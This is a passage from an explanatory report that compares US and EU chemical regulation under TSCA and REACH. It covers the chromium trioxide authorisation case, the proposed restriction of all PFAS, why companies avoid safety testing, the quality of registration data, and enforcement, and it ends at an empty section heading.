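Platers dip metal parts in baths of chromium trioxide to give them a hard, corrosion-resistant coating. The chemical causes lung cancer. ECHA's risk committee estimated that a worker who breathes one microgram of this form of chromium per cubic metre of air throughout a forty-year career has an added risk of dying from lung cancer of about 4 in 1,000, and that the added risk doubles at two micrograms. Because there is no known safe level, companies could not justify the use by showing that they adequately controlled the risk, so they had to justify it by its benefits and the lack of alternatives.

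The EU put chromium trioxide on the authorisation list in 2013, with a sunset date of September 2017. In 2015 a group of suppliers led by Lanxess, a German chemical company, applied on behalf of platers across Europe for six broad uses, including "functional" plating for hardness and the treatment of aircraft parts. ECHA's economic committee thought alternatives were generally not available, but it could not rule them out for every job within such broad categories. The risk committee found that the applicants had not clearly connected their exposure figures to the conditions in particular workshops.

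The European Parliament asked the Commission in 2019 to reject the application, but the Commission granted most of it in December 2020. To address the doubt about alternatives, it allowed functional plating only where the job needed at least one listed property, such as hardness or wear resistance. It also required further information on exposure.

Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for the main contested uses. The Commission had not established that the legal requirements were met, and it could not make up for that by attaching conditions to the authorisation. The list of properties did not show that alternatives were unavailable, because a plater that needs hardness may still be able to get it from another process. The Commission had to determine whether another process would work before it granted the authorisation.

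The case shows that the law places a strict burden on companies but can do little to stop a use while an application is pending. Companies that apply in time may keep using a substance after its sunset date until the Commission decides. Chromium plating therefore continued legally for more than three years without an authorisation. An immediate annulment would have made the application pending again and removed the conditions on the platers, so the Court kept the decision in effect for up to a year.

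The suppliers' broad application also caused much of the trouble. Filing one application for hundreds of workshops reduces paperwork, but applicants can't show that a job has no alternative if the file barely describes it. Separate applications would have been easier to judge, but there would have been many more of them. In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead, and ECHA proposed one in April 2025. It would ban this form of chromium except in specified uses that stay within limits on workers' exposure and on emissions. Authorities would have to justify those limits, and companies would no longer have to make their case individually.

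### What authorities must show for a restriction

Article 68 allows a restriction when a substance poses "an unacceptable risk" that needs action across the EU. A member state or ECHA prepares a dossier setting out the evidence. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) evaluates hazards, emissions and risks, and its Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) looks at costs, alternatives and transition periods. The Commission then drafts the restriction, the member states vote on it, and Parliament and the Council can object.

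So the authorities bear the burden of proof, as EPA does, but the standard is lower because EU courts apply the precautionary principle to the evidence. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), a case about a fuel additive, the Court of Justice held that precaution can justify a restrictive measure when studies leave the risk uncertain but real harm to health remains likely if the risk materialises. The General Court had already held in *Pfizer* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed, that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough.

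Authorities can still lose in court. In 2013 the General Court annulled part of a restriction on cadmium pigments because the Commission had not properly assessed their risk in the plastics to which it extended the ban.

EU law has its own version of the "least burdensome" rule that defeated the American asbestos ban. Under the principle of proportionality, an authority choosing between several suitable measures must take the least onerous. But when the decision involves complex science and policy, EU judges normally intervene only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. They have not generally required the Commission to work out the costs and benefits of every milder option. Much of the difference between the two systems therefore comes from how closely judges review regulators' decisions.

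REACH also has a shortcut that is more precautionary than the ordinary procedure. If a substance is in one of the top two categories of carcinogens, mutagens or reproductive toxicants, the Commission can restrict it in consumer products without sending a dossier through ECHA's two committees. In 2018 it used the shortcut to limit 33 such substances in clothing and shoes. It did not have to show how much of each substance reached people's skin and how many people became ill from it.

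### The proposal to restrict all PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in raincoats, frying pans, medical devices and the production of computer chips. Scientists have linked PFAS exposure to cancer and reduced fertility, but most individual PFAS have had little testing.

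The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden have proposed restricting the whole PFAS family. ECHA calls their plan "the most extensive in the history of the EU", according to AIHA's *European Chemicals Agency Committees Support EU-Wide Regulatory Action on PFAS* (2026). The law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number of substances at around 14,000. The EU's auditors count about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. The difference doesn't affect the proposal's legal scope, because the proposal defines PFAS by their structure. With a few exceptions, it covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a specified kind. A PFAS invented in 2030 would therefore come under the ban without a new dossier.

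| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The five countries announce their plan and start gathering evidence |
| July 2021 | They formally register their intention |
| January 2023 | They submit the dossier |
| March to September 2023 | First public consultation, with more than 5,600 comments |
| August 2025 | ECHA publishes a revised proposal |
| 2 March 2026 | RAC adopts its final opinion |
| 10 March 2026 | SEAC agrees a draft opinion |
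| March to May 2026 | Consultation on SEAC's draft |
| 19 November 2026 | SEAC adopts its final opinion |

According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, SEAC's vote completed almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. The restriction is not yet law, but Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the EU legislation is due in early 2027. White & Case also expects adoption that year in *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*. Companies would then have a transition period before the bans took effect.

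The five countries originally considered banning all uses of PFAS after 18 months, but preferred a ban with exemptions lasting a further five or twelve years for uses with no ready substitute. In the revised proposal, they also consider letting some industries continue under strict emission controls. Both committees support an EU-wide restriction. SEAC favours targeted exemptions, and RAC wants any exempt company to follow a PFAS management plan for its site and report emissions to ECHA.

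CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026) explains that RAC treats PFAS as substances without a safe threshold, so any release may do harm. RAC does this because PFAS persist in the environment. If a factory releases one tonne a year of a substance into a lake and half of what is there breaks down each year, the amount levels off at between one and two tonnes. If nothing breaks down or drains away, the lake holds thirty tonnes after thirty years, and a concentration that was harmless at first may not stay harmless. The five countries estimated that some 4.4 million tonnes of PFAS would reach the environment over thirty years without further action.

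This reasoning lets authorities make one case for the whole family. They show that PFAS (or the substances they break down into) persist and that enough of the well-studied ones do harm, and they don't need a full set of toxicity studies for each of the others. Companies that want an exemption then need to provide evidence that they have no alternative. If the makers of a certain pump seal don't provide it, their product is likely to fall under the general ban. So a restriction can shift some of the burden of proof to companies too, use by use. By contrast, under the Fifth Circuit's ruling on methylene chloride, EPA must find an unreasonable risk in each use it wants to restrict under TSCA.

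### One substance or a whole family

The best evidence for regulating PFAS as a group is the EU's experience of regulating them a few at a time. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average, and that companies often replace the banned chemical with another PFAS. DuPont, for example, had used PFOA to make Teflon and replaced it with GenX, a related chemical. In 2019 the EU identified GenX as a substance of very high concern too.

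If each procedure took five years and twenty ran at once, the EU would need 350 years to go through the 1,400 PFAS in use individually. It has restricted some PFAS in small sub-families, which is quicker, but companies can still switch to a similar chemical outside the sub-family.

Registration was supposed to supply the missing evidence, but the auditors concluded that the "no data, no market" principle has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because EU law has not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most of them. A regulator that waits for proof on each substance therefore gives companies a reason to switch to substances that nobody has studied.

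However, a group ban will also cover some chemicals that do little harm. Industry says this is true of fluoropolymers, the large molecules in non-stick coatings and seals, because they are too big to enter living cells. Regulators reply that factories emit other PFAS when they make fluoropolymers, and that disposal can release more. Both points can be true, which is a reason to consider controls on factories and waste as well as a ban on the product.

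Suppose a family of 1,000 chemicals is in use, 700 of them are harmful, and nobody yet knows which. If regulators wait for proof on each chemical, all 700 harmful ones stay on sale at the start, whereas banning the whole family also removes the 300 harmless ones. The better choice depends on how much harm the 700 do, how badly people need the 300, and which mistake is easier to correct. The EU can exempt a useful chemical later, though the factory that made it may have closed by then. Removing a persistent chemical from groundwater is much harder.

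A stronger objection to group restrictions is how long they take. The PFAS process is fast per chemical, although critics often call it slow. ECHA has evaluated thousands of substances in about the time the EU normally needs for one. But the most dangerous PFAS have to wait along with the rest. The auditors found that the EU has not started any other new PFAS restriction since the five countries made their proposal. A separate restriction on PFAS in firefighting foam, which was already under way, became law in October 2025.

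Some governments have stopped waiting for the EU to restrict PFAS. France banned them in cosmetics and most clothing from January 2026, and Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing ‘forever chemicals’ sooner than EU* (2026) reports that Sweden plans its own ban on PFAS in everyday products. In NewsIreland.EU's *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (2026), a Commission spokesperson defends the pace, saying that the restriction's complexity is "unprecedented" and that a thorough assessment will make it legally robust. That is a fair concern for a ban on this scale, which companies are almost certain to challenge in court, but it is a weaker reason to leave well-documented uses unrestricted for years. The EU could have restricted those uses first while it kept working on the whole PFAS family, though this would have meant more work for the same committees.

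### Is REACH really precautionary?

Scholars were arguing about the role of precaution in REACH before it took effect. In *The Draft REACH Regime*, Bergkamp and Hanekamp (2003) criticised the plan as costly precautionary regulation. By contrast, Hansen, Carlsen and Tickner (2007) doubted in *Chemicals regulation and precaution* that REACH fully incorporates the precautionary principle.

There is good reason for doubt, because authorities must initiate both authorisation and restriction. Registrations for the smallest volumes contain little data, so authorities may never learn that a substance requires action. Rudén and Hansson (2010) stressed this last point and called REACH "but the first step".

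Defenders of REACH can reply that requiring companies to produce data is itself precautionary, because it removes much of the advantage they had under Europe's older laws from leaving a substance untested. They can also point to the court rulings on lead chromate and chromium trioxide, which came long after 2007 and placed a heavier burden on applicants for authorisation than the Commission had wanted.

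Part of this disagreement is about what "precaution" means. REACH is precautionary throughout if the word means collecting information before anyone has shown harm, but only authorisation comes close to the stricter meaning, that a product stays off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe enough. Hansen, Carlsen and Tickner were right to be sceptical by the stricter standard, and the auditors' findings on PFAS suggest that REACH often fails to meet the weaker one as well. Under either definition, Article 1 has had less practical effect than the rules on who must file, who must list and what happens while a decision is pending.

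### What the abandoned revision would have changed

The REACH revision that the Commission dropped in April 2026 could have made the law much more precautionary. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised to extend the shortcut for carcinogens in consumer products to other groups, including chemicals that disrupt hormones. It also planned to require companies to register some polymers, which are now largely exempt, and to account for people's exposure to several chemicals at once.

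The strategy also proposed to allow the most harmful chemicals only in "essential" uses. In 2024 the Commission defined a use as essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there are no acceptable alternatives. Under this definition, PFAS in a heart valve might qualify, but PFAS in ski wax would not. The proposal would have made it harder for companies to defend a harmful use on economic value alone. However, the definition is only guidance, and regulators applying REACH still consider whether benefits outweigh risks.

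The Commission can still update the technical annexes, which contain the data requirements and the lists of restricted and authorised substances, with the agreement of the member states. Changing the articles on who must prove what requires a new law from Parliament and the Council, and the Commission has no plans to propose a full revision. Seven months after the Commission gave up on a full revision, the European Court of Auditors recommended that it speed up the decision on PFAS by 2027 and streamline its procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029.

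## Who produces the safety data, and how good they are

TSCA and REACH both depend on toxicity tests, which someone has to pay for. The company that makes a chemical is the obvious choice because it knows the product and earns money from it, but it has good reasons not to test unless it is required to.

### Why companies prefer not to know

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) set out those reasons. Testing is expensive, and good results are worth little to the company that pays for them. A study in which rats don't get cancer rules out only one kind of harm under one kind of exposure, so it doesn't show that the chemical is safe. Customers can't check a manufacturer's safety claims and tend to discount them. Competitors who sell the same chemical can use the good results without paying for the tests. Bad results count against a product even when nobody is sure that they apply to people. They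 can also lead to lawsuits, because plaintiffs in US courts generally have to prove that a product harmed them, and the company's own study may give them the evidence they need.

Suppose a company earns $10 million from a solvent. A test would cost $300,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a hazard, which would cost the company $5 million in lost sales. A good result earns it nothing. On average the company loses $1.3 million by testing, so it doesn't test. If the hazard would otherwise do $20 million of harm to other people, the test is worth $4 million to them on average, and society as a whole would gain $2.7 million from it. A law that bans sale without the test changes the company's decision, because it would now lose the whole $10 million by not testing. (An AI developer faces much the same choice over whether to evaluate a model for a danger that nobody has asked about.)

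TSCA slightly reduced companies' already weak incentive to investigate their chemicals' risks, because a company must tell EPA immediately if it learns that its chemical poses a substantial risk but has nothing to report if it never investigates.

Wagner's examples include tobacco, breast implants and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker's own scientists complained about the lack of safety tests. These products ended up in court, so they show that companies sometimes choose not to investigate risks, but not how often. That ignorance can also hurt the company. Merrell Dow did little testing of its morning-sickness drug Bendectin and lost early lawsuits over birth defects, though later research largely cleared the drug.

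Broader figures fit Wagner's account better. In 1998 EPA looked for six basic kinds of data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the US in amounts above a million pounds a year. GAO reported that only 7% had all six and 43% had none. Even a trade association estimated that a third of high-volume chemicals lacked enough data for a basic screening.

### Testing existing chemicals in the United States

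Congress knew in 1976 that companies weren't testing enough. Markell, in *An Overview of TSCA, its History and Key Underlying Assumptions*, quotes Senator Pearson, one of the bill's sponsors: "Chemicals, not people, must be put to the test." But the law grandfathered some 62,000 chemicals and left EPA to show that a test was necessary for each one.

EPA had to show a possible risk before it could require tests, but evidence of risk mostly comes from tests. It could rely on large production and wide exposure instead, but it also lacked data on how many people came into contact with a chemical, by what route and in what amounts. It had to estimate most of this because it couldn't take measurements for thousands of chemicals.

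By 2005, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had reviewed about 2% of them internally. EPA officials told GAO that each test rule took between two and ten years. The pace had improved only a little by 2013, when GAO found that EPA had required tests for another 34 chemicals since 2009. Rules still took three to five years, and companies then needed at least two more to do the tests.

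EPA also tried to persuade companies to provide data. From 1979 it negotiated voluntary testing agreements, until a federal court ruled in 1984 that these couldn't replace formal rules for chemicals that a government committee had singled out for testing. EPA then turned to enforceable agreements, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. Its most ambitious attempt was the High Production Volume Challenge of 1998, in which it asked companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals.

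Companies agreed to supply data for all but about 300 of those, a much better response than we would expect from Wagner's argument. One likely reason is that most of the industry took part at once, so few companies were paying for data while their competitors supplied none. Companies could also send in existing studies or model predictions instead of doing full testing, and GAO doubted that the results would be enough to judge a chemical's risks.

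The 2016 amendments largely solved this circular problem by letting EPA order tests when it needs data for a risk evaluation or a new-chemical review, without first finding a possible risk. EPA must explain why it needs the data. It was slow to use this power. According to Bergeson and Engler, it issued its first such orders for existing chemicals under evaluation in January 2021, covering nine chemicals. In 2022 it began a series of 24 planned orders for PFAS, and it had issued three by the end of 2023. Companies challenged some of the orders in court and, in Bergeson and Engler's view, largely won, because EPA had drafted them in haste and had no system for running a testing programme. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future complains instead that EPA under President Trump has shirked its duty to require tests. Both criticisms could be right, since EPA is unlikely to get good at ordering tests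 if it rarely does so.

### New chemicals in the United States

A company that wants to make a new chemical must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. The notice must describe the chemical's structure, production method, production volume and intended use, and how workers and the environment may be exposed. The company must also include any test results it already has, but it doesn't have to produce new ones. EPA told GAO in 2005 that most notices contained no test data of any kind, and only about 15% contained health or safety test data.

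EPA fills the gaps with structural models. These use test results from chemicals with a similar molecular structure, on the assumption that the new chemical will behave in much the same way. For example, if a tested chemical kills fish at 5 milligrams per litre, a model might predict that an otherwise identical new chemical with a slightly longer carbon chain will kill them at 3.

The models' record is mixed. In 1993 EPA and the EU compared EPA's predictions with test results that companies had filed in Europe. The models were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly but worse at identifying those that break down quickly. A 2001 study by PPG Industries, a paint and chemical company, found them highly accurate in predicting whether polymers would poison trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae. They are weakest on general health effects, where predictions depend on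 finding a tested chemical that is similar enough. EPA replied that it uses the models only for screening, and that they are more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. It based the second claim on limited validation studies. Better models would need more test data, but EPA relies on models because test data are scarce.

Despite these limits, EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted by 2005. In over 1,600 of these cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after EPA said it planned to require tests or restrict the chemical.

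A chemical's production and use can also change after EPA's review. A company might describe a plan to make 10 tonnes a year for sealed machinery, and later sell 1,000 tonnes for use in floor cleaner. To prevent this, a "significant new use rule" requires any company to notify EPA before it uses the chemical in specified new ways. An order on a new chemical binds only the company that filed the notice, so these rules also extend EPA's restrictions to other manufacturers. EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (25–2.5e)* (2025) puts the cost of notifying a new use at $45,496 for a large company, including a fee of $37,000. Here too, the company does not have to run new tests, although EPA warns that it may be more likely to restrict the use if the company sends no test data.

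### "May present" and "not likely to present"

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA took no action within 90 days, or 180 with an extension. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) explains that the agency must now reach one of five conclusions about every new chemical before production begins:

- It presents an unreasonable risk.
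- There is too little information to judge it.
- There is too little information, and it may present an unreasonable risk.
- Companies will make it in large quantities, and a lot of it may reach people or the environment.
- It is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

EPA must restrict the chemical in the first four cases, and the company can proceed freely only in the last. But "may" and "not likely" overlap in ordinary English. A chemical with a 5% chance of causing serious harm may cause it but isn't likely to. TSCA has no rule for which description should prevail.

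In practice EPA reads "not likely" narrowly. According to *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), EPA applies it only to chemicals with a low hazard to both health and the environment. EPA decides that all others "may present" an unreasonable risk, because somebody might use them in a way that exceeds its safety thresholds. Bergeson and Engler report that EPA has restricted 85% of new chemicals since 2016, compared with about 24% before.

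Engler, who testified to the Senate for a coalition of chemical companies, gave the example of a biodegradable laundry ingredient. EPA's only concern was harm to aquatic life, and its own worst-case assumptions showed no risk. The company calculated that a known processing site would exceed EPA's threshold only if it handled seven times the planned annual production, more than the entire US detergent market could use. EPA restricted the ingredient anyway, because it couldn't rule out that someone would exceed the threshold.

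There is a reasonable case for EPA's general approach. TSCA requires EPA to consider "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as those the company intends. Without a restriction, the company can increase production or find new uses without asking EPA again, and other companies can make the chemical too. But this argument is much stronger for a chemical with little data than for Engler's laundry ingredient, and a use that would need several times the national market is hard to call foreseeable.

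The dispute also affects how much testing companies do. Engler says they avoid the expense because tests don't speed up the review, which usually runs well past its deadline, and prevent a restriction only if they show low hazard. In the solvent example, if EPA will restrict the product whatever the test shows, the company again gains nothing by spending $300,000 on it. Engler speaks for an industry that wants fewer restrictions, but the incentive he describes is real. EPA could encourage testing by imposing lighter conditions on chemicals with good test data, without clearing every tested chemical.

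### What companies must file under REACH

The annexes to REACH set out which data a company must add at each tonnage. The main requirements are:

| Tonnes a year | Main data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; a test for mutations in bacteria; short-term poisoning; effects on water fleas and algae; whether it breaks down easily |
| 10 | Mutation tests on mammalian cells; a 28-day toxicity study in animals; a screening study for effects on reproduction; short-term effects on fish; a chemical safety report |
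| 100 | A 90-day toxicity study; effects on unborn young; long-term effects on water fleas and fish; build-up in living things; a full reproduction study if earlier results raise concern |
| 1,000 | A full reproduction study in any case; effects on unborn young in a second species; long-term effects on soil organisms; sometimes a cancer study |

The rule of "no data, no market" has exceptions at both low and high tonnages. For many existing substances below 10 tonnes, companies need to file only data on physical properties unless there are signs of a hazard. At 100 tonnes and above, a company that lacks one of the longer studies, which are the most informative, files a proposal to carry it out so that ECHA can prevent unnecessary animal tests. The company can sell the substance while it waits for ECHA's decision and then for the results.

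Tonnage does not measure how toxic a substance is, and each company counts only its own tonnage. If ten companies each sell 90 tonnes of the same substance, 900 tonnes reach the market without the tests required at 100 tonnes.

REACH slowly phased in registration for substances that were already on sale, but unlike TSCA's grandfathering, the phase-in came to an end. The deadline was November 2010 for substances at 1,000 tonnes or more and for some of the most hazardous ones at lower volumes, and May 2013 for those at 100 tonnes or more. The last deadline, for everything above one tonne, passed at the end of May 2018 (EVISA (2018)). By then companies had registered about 21,500 substances, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the Commission had estimated were on the market in 2001.

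Companies that make the same substance normally register it together. One files the shared data, and the others pay part of the cost. They must share animal studies instead of repeating them. This partly solves Wagner's problem of competitors who benefit from a study without paying for it.

REACH treats animal testing as a last resort, so companies can also use "read-across", inferring a substance's properties from tests on a similar one. For example, a company might argue that its untested solvent breaks down in the body into the same products as one that has already passed a 90-day study. EPA's structural models rely on the same logic, but in Europe the company makes the prediction about its own product, and the prediction stands unless ECHA examines the file and rejects it.

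### How good the registration files are

Before a company can start selling a chemical, ECHA checks only that its file is complete, so the evidence on data quality comes from later reviews. Two German federal bodies, the Environment Agency and the Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), carried out the most systematic reviews.

The reviewers began with substances registered at 1,000 tonnes or more. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2015) covers the first screening, of 1,932 files. Only one file met the requirements on every point examined, according to BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, a summary from the German environment ministry. The reviewers couldn't reach a firm conclusion on 42%, so well over half had at least one clear failure. Common faults were testing a material that didn't match the registered substance and not following the right test method. After a closer look at the undecided cases,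 BfR reported that on average about a third of the files met the requirements for a given type of data, a third lacked important data, and a third remained undecided.

In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. They screened 2,053 files for eight types of data, including mutations, reproduction and harm to aquatic life. They then checked companies' reasons for leaving out standard tests in a random sample of 500 files. On average, 45% of the entries met the requirements, 24% failed and 31% remained undecided. The failure rate was highest for environmental toxicity, at 46%, so at least 46% of the files failed on one or more types of data. For reproductive toxicity, the reviewers couldn't reach a conclusion on 76% of entries.

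Only 12% of the entries screened contained an accepted standard test on the substance itself. In 57%, the company gave a reason for not testing or used other evidence, most often read-across. Of the read-across arguments in the sample, 61% met the reviewers' criteria, 17% failed and 21% remained undecided.

These results are hard to turn into a single verdict on REACH. The reviewers checked whether a read-across argument had a justification and an acceptable study, but not whether the science was convincing, so some of the entries they passed may be poor. Some of the undecided entries may be good, because an older study that doesn't follow the standard method can still be reliable. BfR also pointed out that companies are supposed to avoid animal tests where they can, so a missing test isn't necessarily a fault.

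ECHA's own compliance checks are more thorough, but it originally had to check only 5% of files in each tonnage band. After criticism of data quality, the European Commission (2019) proposed raising this to 20%. ECHA also planned to screen every file submitted before the 2018 deadline and to check at least 30% of substances, starting with those above 100 tonnes. By the end of 2023, it had checked 21% of full registrations (JD Supra). A year later, it had checked 34% of those at 100 tonnes or more (Bergeson & Campbell, *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*).

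Most of ECHA's compliance checks find missing data. Kennedys' *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers* reports that 93% of the files ECHA checked for full compliance in 2021 needed more data. In 2025, 214 checks led to 208 requests for more data (Product Safety Letter, *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025*, 2026). ECHA picks files that it already suspects of having gaps, so the German random sample is a better guide to the average file.

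Companies usually supply the data once ECHA insists. In REACH's first decade, ECHA completed 1,442 evaluations, and 1,235 ended with compliant information. In 2025 it judged 70% of replies sufficient and asked national authorities to take enforcement action on the rest. This suggests that many companies could have filed better data from the start but had little reason to while a check was unlikely. Poor data and out-of-date registrations are still among the remaining difficulties, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*, which covers a review that ECHA published in 2026.

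Even so, REACH has produced far more data than TSCA did. The German reviewers checked companies' files against a long list of demanding studies, whereas EPA in 1998 looked for only six basic kinds of data and found none for 43% of the chemicals. A file that fails the German review may still contain more data than EPA had on most of the chemicals on the US market.

### One plasticiser in both systems

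Suppose a company makes 500 tonnes a year of a plasticiser, an additive that softens plastic. This plasticiser reduces fertility in rats at moderate doses, but nobody has studied its long-term effects or suspects it of harm.

If the plasticiser has been on the US market since before 1976, the company has never had to test it. Its volume, 1.1 million pounds a year, is high enough that EPA might have asked for basic data under the voluntary programme of 1998. EPA could order tests today, but it would first have to select this chemical from the more than 40,000 that GAO counts as active in US commerce. At the legal minimum of twenty evaluations at a time, each lasting about three years, EPA would need 6,000 years to evaluate them all. The effect on fertility will probably stay unknown unless an outside researcher happens to find it.

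If the plasticiser is new to the US, the company files a premanufacture notice with whatever data it has, which may be none. EPA's models will predict the fertility problem only if someone has found it in a similar chemical. Suppose the models miss it but predict moderate toxicity to fish. EPA then concludes that the plasticiser "may present" an unreasonable risk, limits releases to water, and extends the limits to other companies through a significant new use rule. EPA may also require toxicity tests once production passes a certain volume. Otherwise the company can sell the plasticiser without anyone having tested its effect on fertility.

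In the EU, a long-used plasticiser at this volume had to be registered by May 2013, with all the data in the first three rows of the table. A new one needs the same data by the time it reaches this volume, but the company can add them as its sales grow. At 5 tonnes a year, the plasticiser needs only the data in the first row, which has no fertility test. The screening study required at 10 tonnes could reveal the problem, and a bad result would lead to a full reproduction study at 100 tonnes.

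| | Long-used plasticiser | New plasticiser |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No tests unless EPA orders them; no restrictions | No tests required for the notice; EPA predicts the hazards and probably restricts it |
| European Union | Data for 100 tonnes due by 2013; sale continues | Same data, added as sales grow; no approval needed |

The European company could still avoid the screening study by using read-across from a similar plasticiser that doesn't affect fertility. If the comparison is wrong, the file will still look complete, and the mistake may go unnoticed until ECHA checks the file. By the end of 2024, ECHA had not checked about two-thirds of the registrations at this volume.

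## Enforcement, costs and results of the two laws

A legal duty has little effect if breaking it costs a company less than obeying it. EPA enforces TSCA itself and can seek large fines. Under REACH, ECHA checks the data but cannot fine anyone, while each country runs its own inspections and sets its own penalties.

### Penalties in the United States

EPA can fine a company for every day a violation lasts, and it can ask a court to stop sales. Engler gave the Senate three examples of fines in March 2026. A company that exports a restricted new chemical without telling EPA faces a fine of more than $10,000 for each missing notice. An error in the production report that companies file every four years can cost about $25,000 per chemical. A company that can't document that it stayed within EPA's limits on releases or exposure can owe nearly $50,000 a day.

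In one of Engler's examples, a new employee takes every required precaution with a chemical but fails to keep the required records. If a supervisor notices only after six months, the fines could reach $6.5 million. Engler gave no figures for how often EPA collects such fines, but customers may avoid a restricted chemical just because they are possible.

These penalties mostly affect chemicals that EPA has already restricted, because a company can be penalized only for breaking an existing duty. For example, the maker of a solvent that has been on the market since before 1976 can't be fined for having no safety data if EPA has never ordered tests.

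### Inspections and fines in Europe

When ECHA finds gaps in a registration file, it orders the company to fill them by a deadline. If the company doesn't, ECHA informs the national authorities, which decide whether to punish the company. The company can usually keep selling the chemical in the meantime. In its 2018 review of REACH, the European Commission recorded complaints that companies with deficient files faced no sanctions. Some of those consulted also thought companies had little incentive to file good data, because regulators are more likely to act against a chemical whose hazards are well documented. Wagner described much the same incentive in the United States.

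Most countries divide enforcement among several bodies, such as labour inspectorates, environment agencies and customs. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) hosts a forum where countries plan joint inspections. The table gives results from two of these joint projects, described in ECHA's *FORUM REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) and *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025).

| Inspections | Sample | Failures |
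|---|---|---|
| Registration, 2019 | 813 companies in 28 countries; 1,193 substances that needed registration | 15% broke a registration duty, including 6.5% with no registration at all |
| Imports, 2024: registration | Part of 2,603 checks in 29 countries | 7% of substances imported on their own, 32% of those in mixtures |
| Imports, 2024: restrictions | Part of the same 2,603 checks | 16% |
| Imports, 2024: authorisation | 21 cases | 4 had no valid authorisation |

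In 2019 inspectors found 180 failures. They gave written advice 76 times and verbal advice 25 times, and issued 42 orders. By the time of reporting they had also issued 17 fines, about one for every ten failures, and had filed criminal complaints or involved prosecutors in 36 cases.

Suppose a company can save €100,000 by leaving out a study, and an inspector has a 5% chance of noticing. If one in ten of the omissions that inspectors notice leads to a fine, the fine would have to be about €20 million to offset the expected saving. The true figure is slightly lower, because some of the companies caught would also have to pay for the study. Few fines are that large, so REACH must rely heavily on companies' willingness to obey the law and their fear of prosecution or bad publicity.

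Checks at the border work better. When inspectors found illegal goods before customs released them, 88% never reached the market and another 8% reached it only after the importer had fixed the problem. But some violations recur. Inspectors have found toxic metals in imported jewellery in successive projects, with little improvement. In 2024, a quarter of the products they checked for asbestos contained it illegally, mostly parts for radio-controlled model cars.

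Compliance also varies with a product's origin. In an earlier project covering 22 restrictions, 82% of products complied, according to the European Environment Agency's *Compliance with REACH restriction and authorisation measures*. The failure rate was 10% for products from the EU and its close neighbours but 39% for products whose origin inspectors couldn't identify.

Inspectors often choose products they already suspect, so these rates probably overstate the share of products on the market that are illegal. We also can't use them to judge whether companies obey REACH more than TSCA, because the American figures are amounts that EPA may seek, while the European ones describe what inspectors found and did.

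### How many chemicals, and how quickly

By 2007 EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under section 6 of TSCA. GAO lists them as PCBs, certain chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. The EU adopted 20 restrictions under REACH between 2010 and 2020 and rejected two, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021).

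The EU has also been somewhat faster. EPA spent ten years on its first asbestos rule and more than seven on methylene chloride, and lost both in court. The EU takes about five years on average to restrict a PFAS, though its proposal to restrict the whole family will have taken about seven years if it becomes law in 2027. These periods start when officials began work. Both systems would look much slower, especially on asbestos, if the periods started with the first scientific warnings.

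Asbestos is also a reason to be careful about crediting REACH for the EU's greater speed. The EU's asbestos ban took full effect in 2005, nineteen years before EPA's current one, but it was made under older laws, as REACH did not take effect until 2007.

The number of restrictions is a poor measure of protection. One restriction may cover a single chemical in a single product, or dozens of chemicals in all clothing. Some cost almost nothing because industry has already abandoned the substance, so they add to the count without changing anyone's exposure. The comparison also depends on whether we count restrictions on new chemicals. EPA has made decisions on more than 1,500 new chemicals since 2016 and restricted about 85% of them, so counting these restrictions would put the United States far ahead of the EU.

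Many American states and localities have regulated chemicals that EPA had not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. People who fall ill can also sue the manufacturer, and Engler says that companies put warnings on hazardous products partly to protect themselves from such lawsuits. So if Americans' exposure to a chemical falls, EPA may have contributed little to the decline.

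EPA's delays have left states more room to act. Federal law normally limits what states can do about a chemical once EPA has taken it up, but EPA has missed so many deadlines that states remain free to regulate 35 of the 40 existing chemicals under review, according to *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* (Freedhoff, 2026). Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, also told the Senate in March 2026 that EPA had not proposed or finished any section 6 rules in the past year for chemicals it had already evaluated.

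### Staff and money

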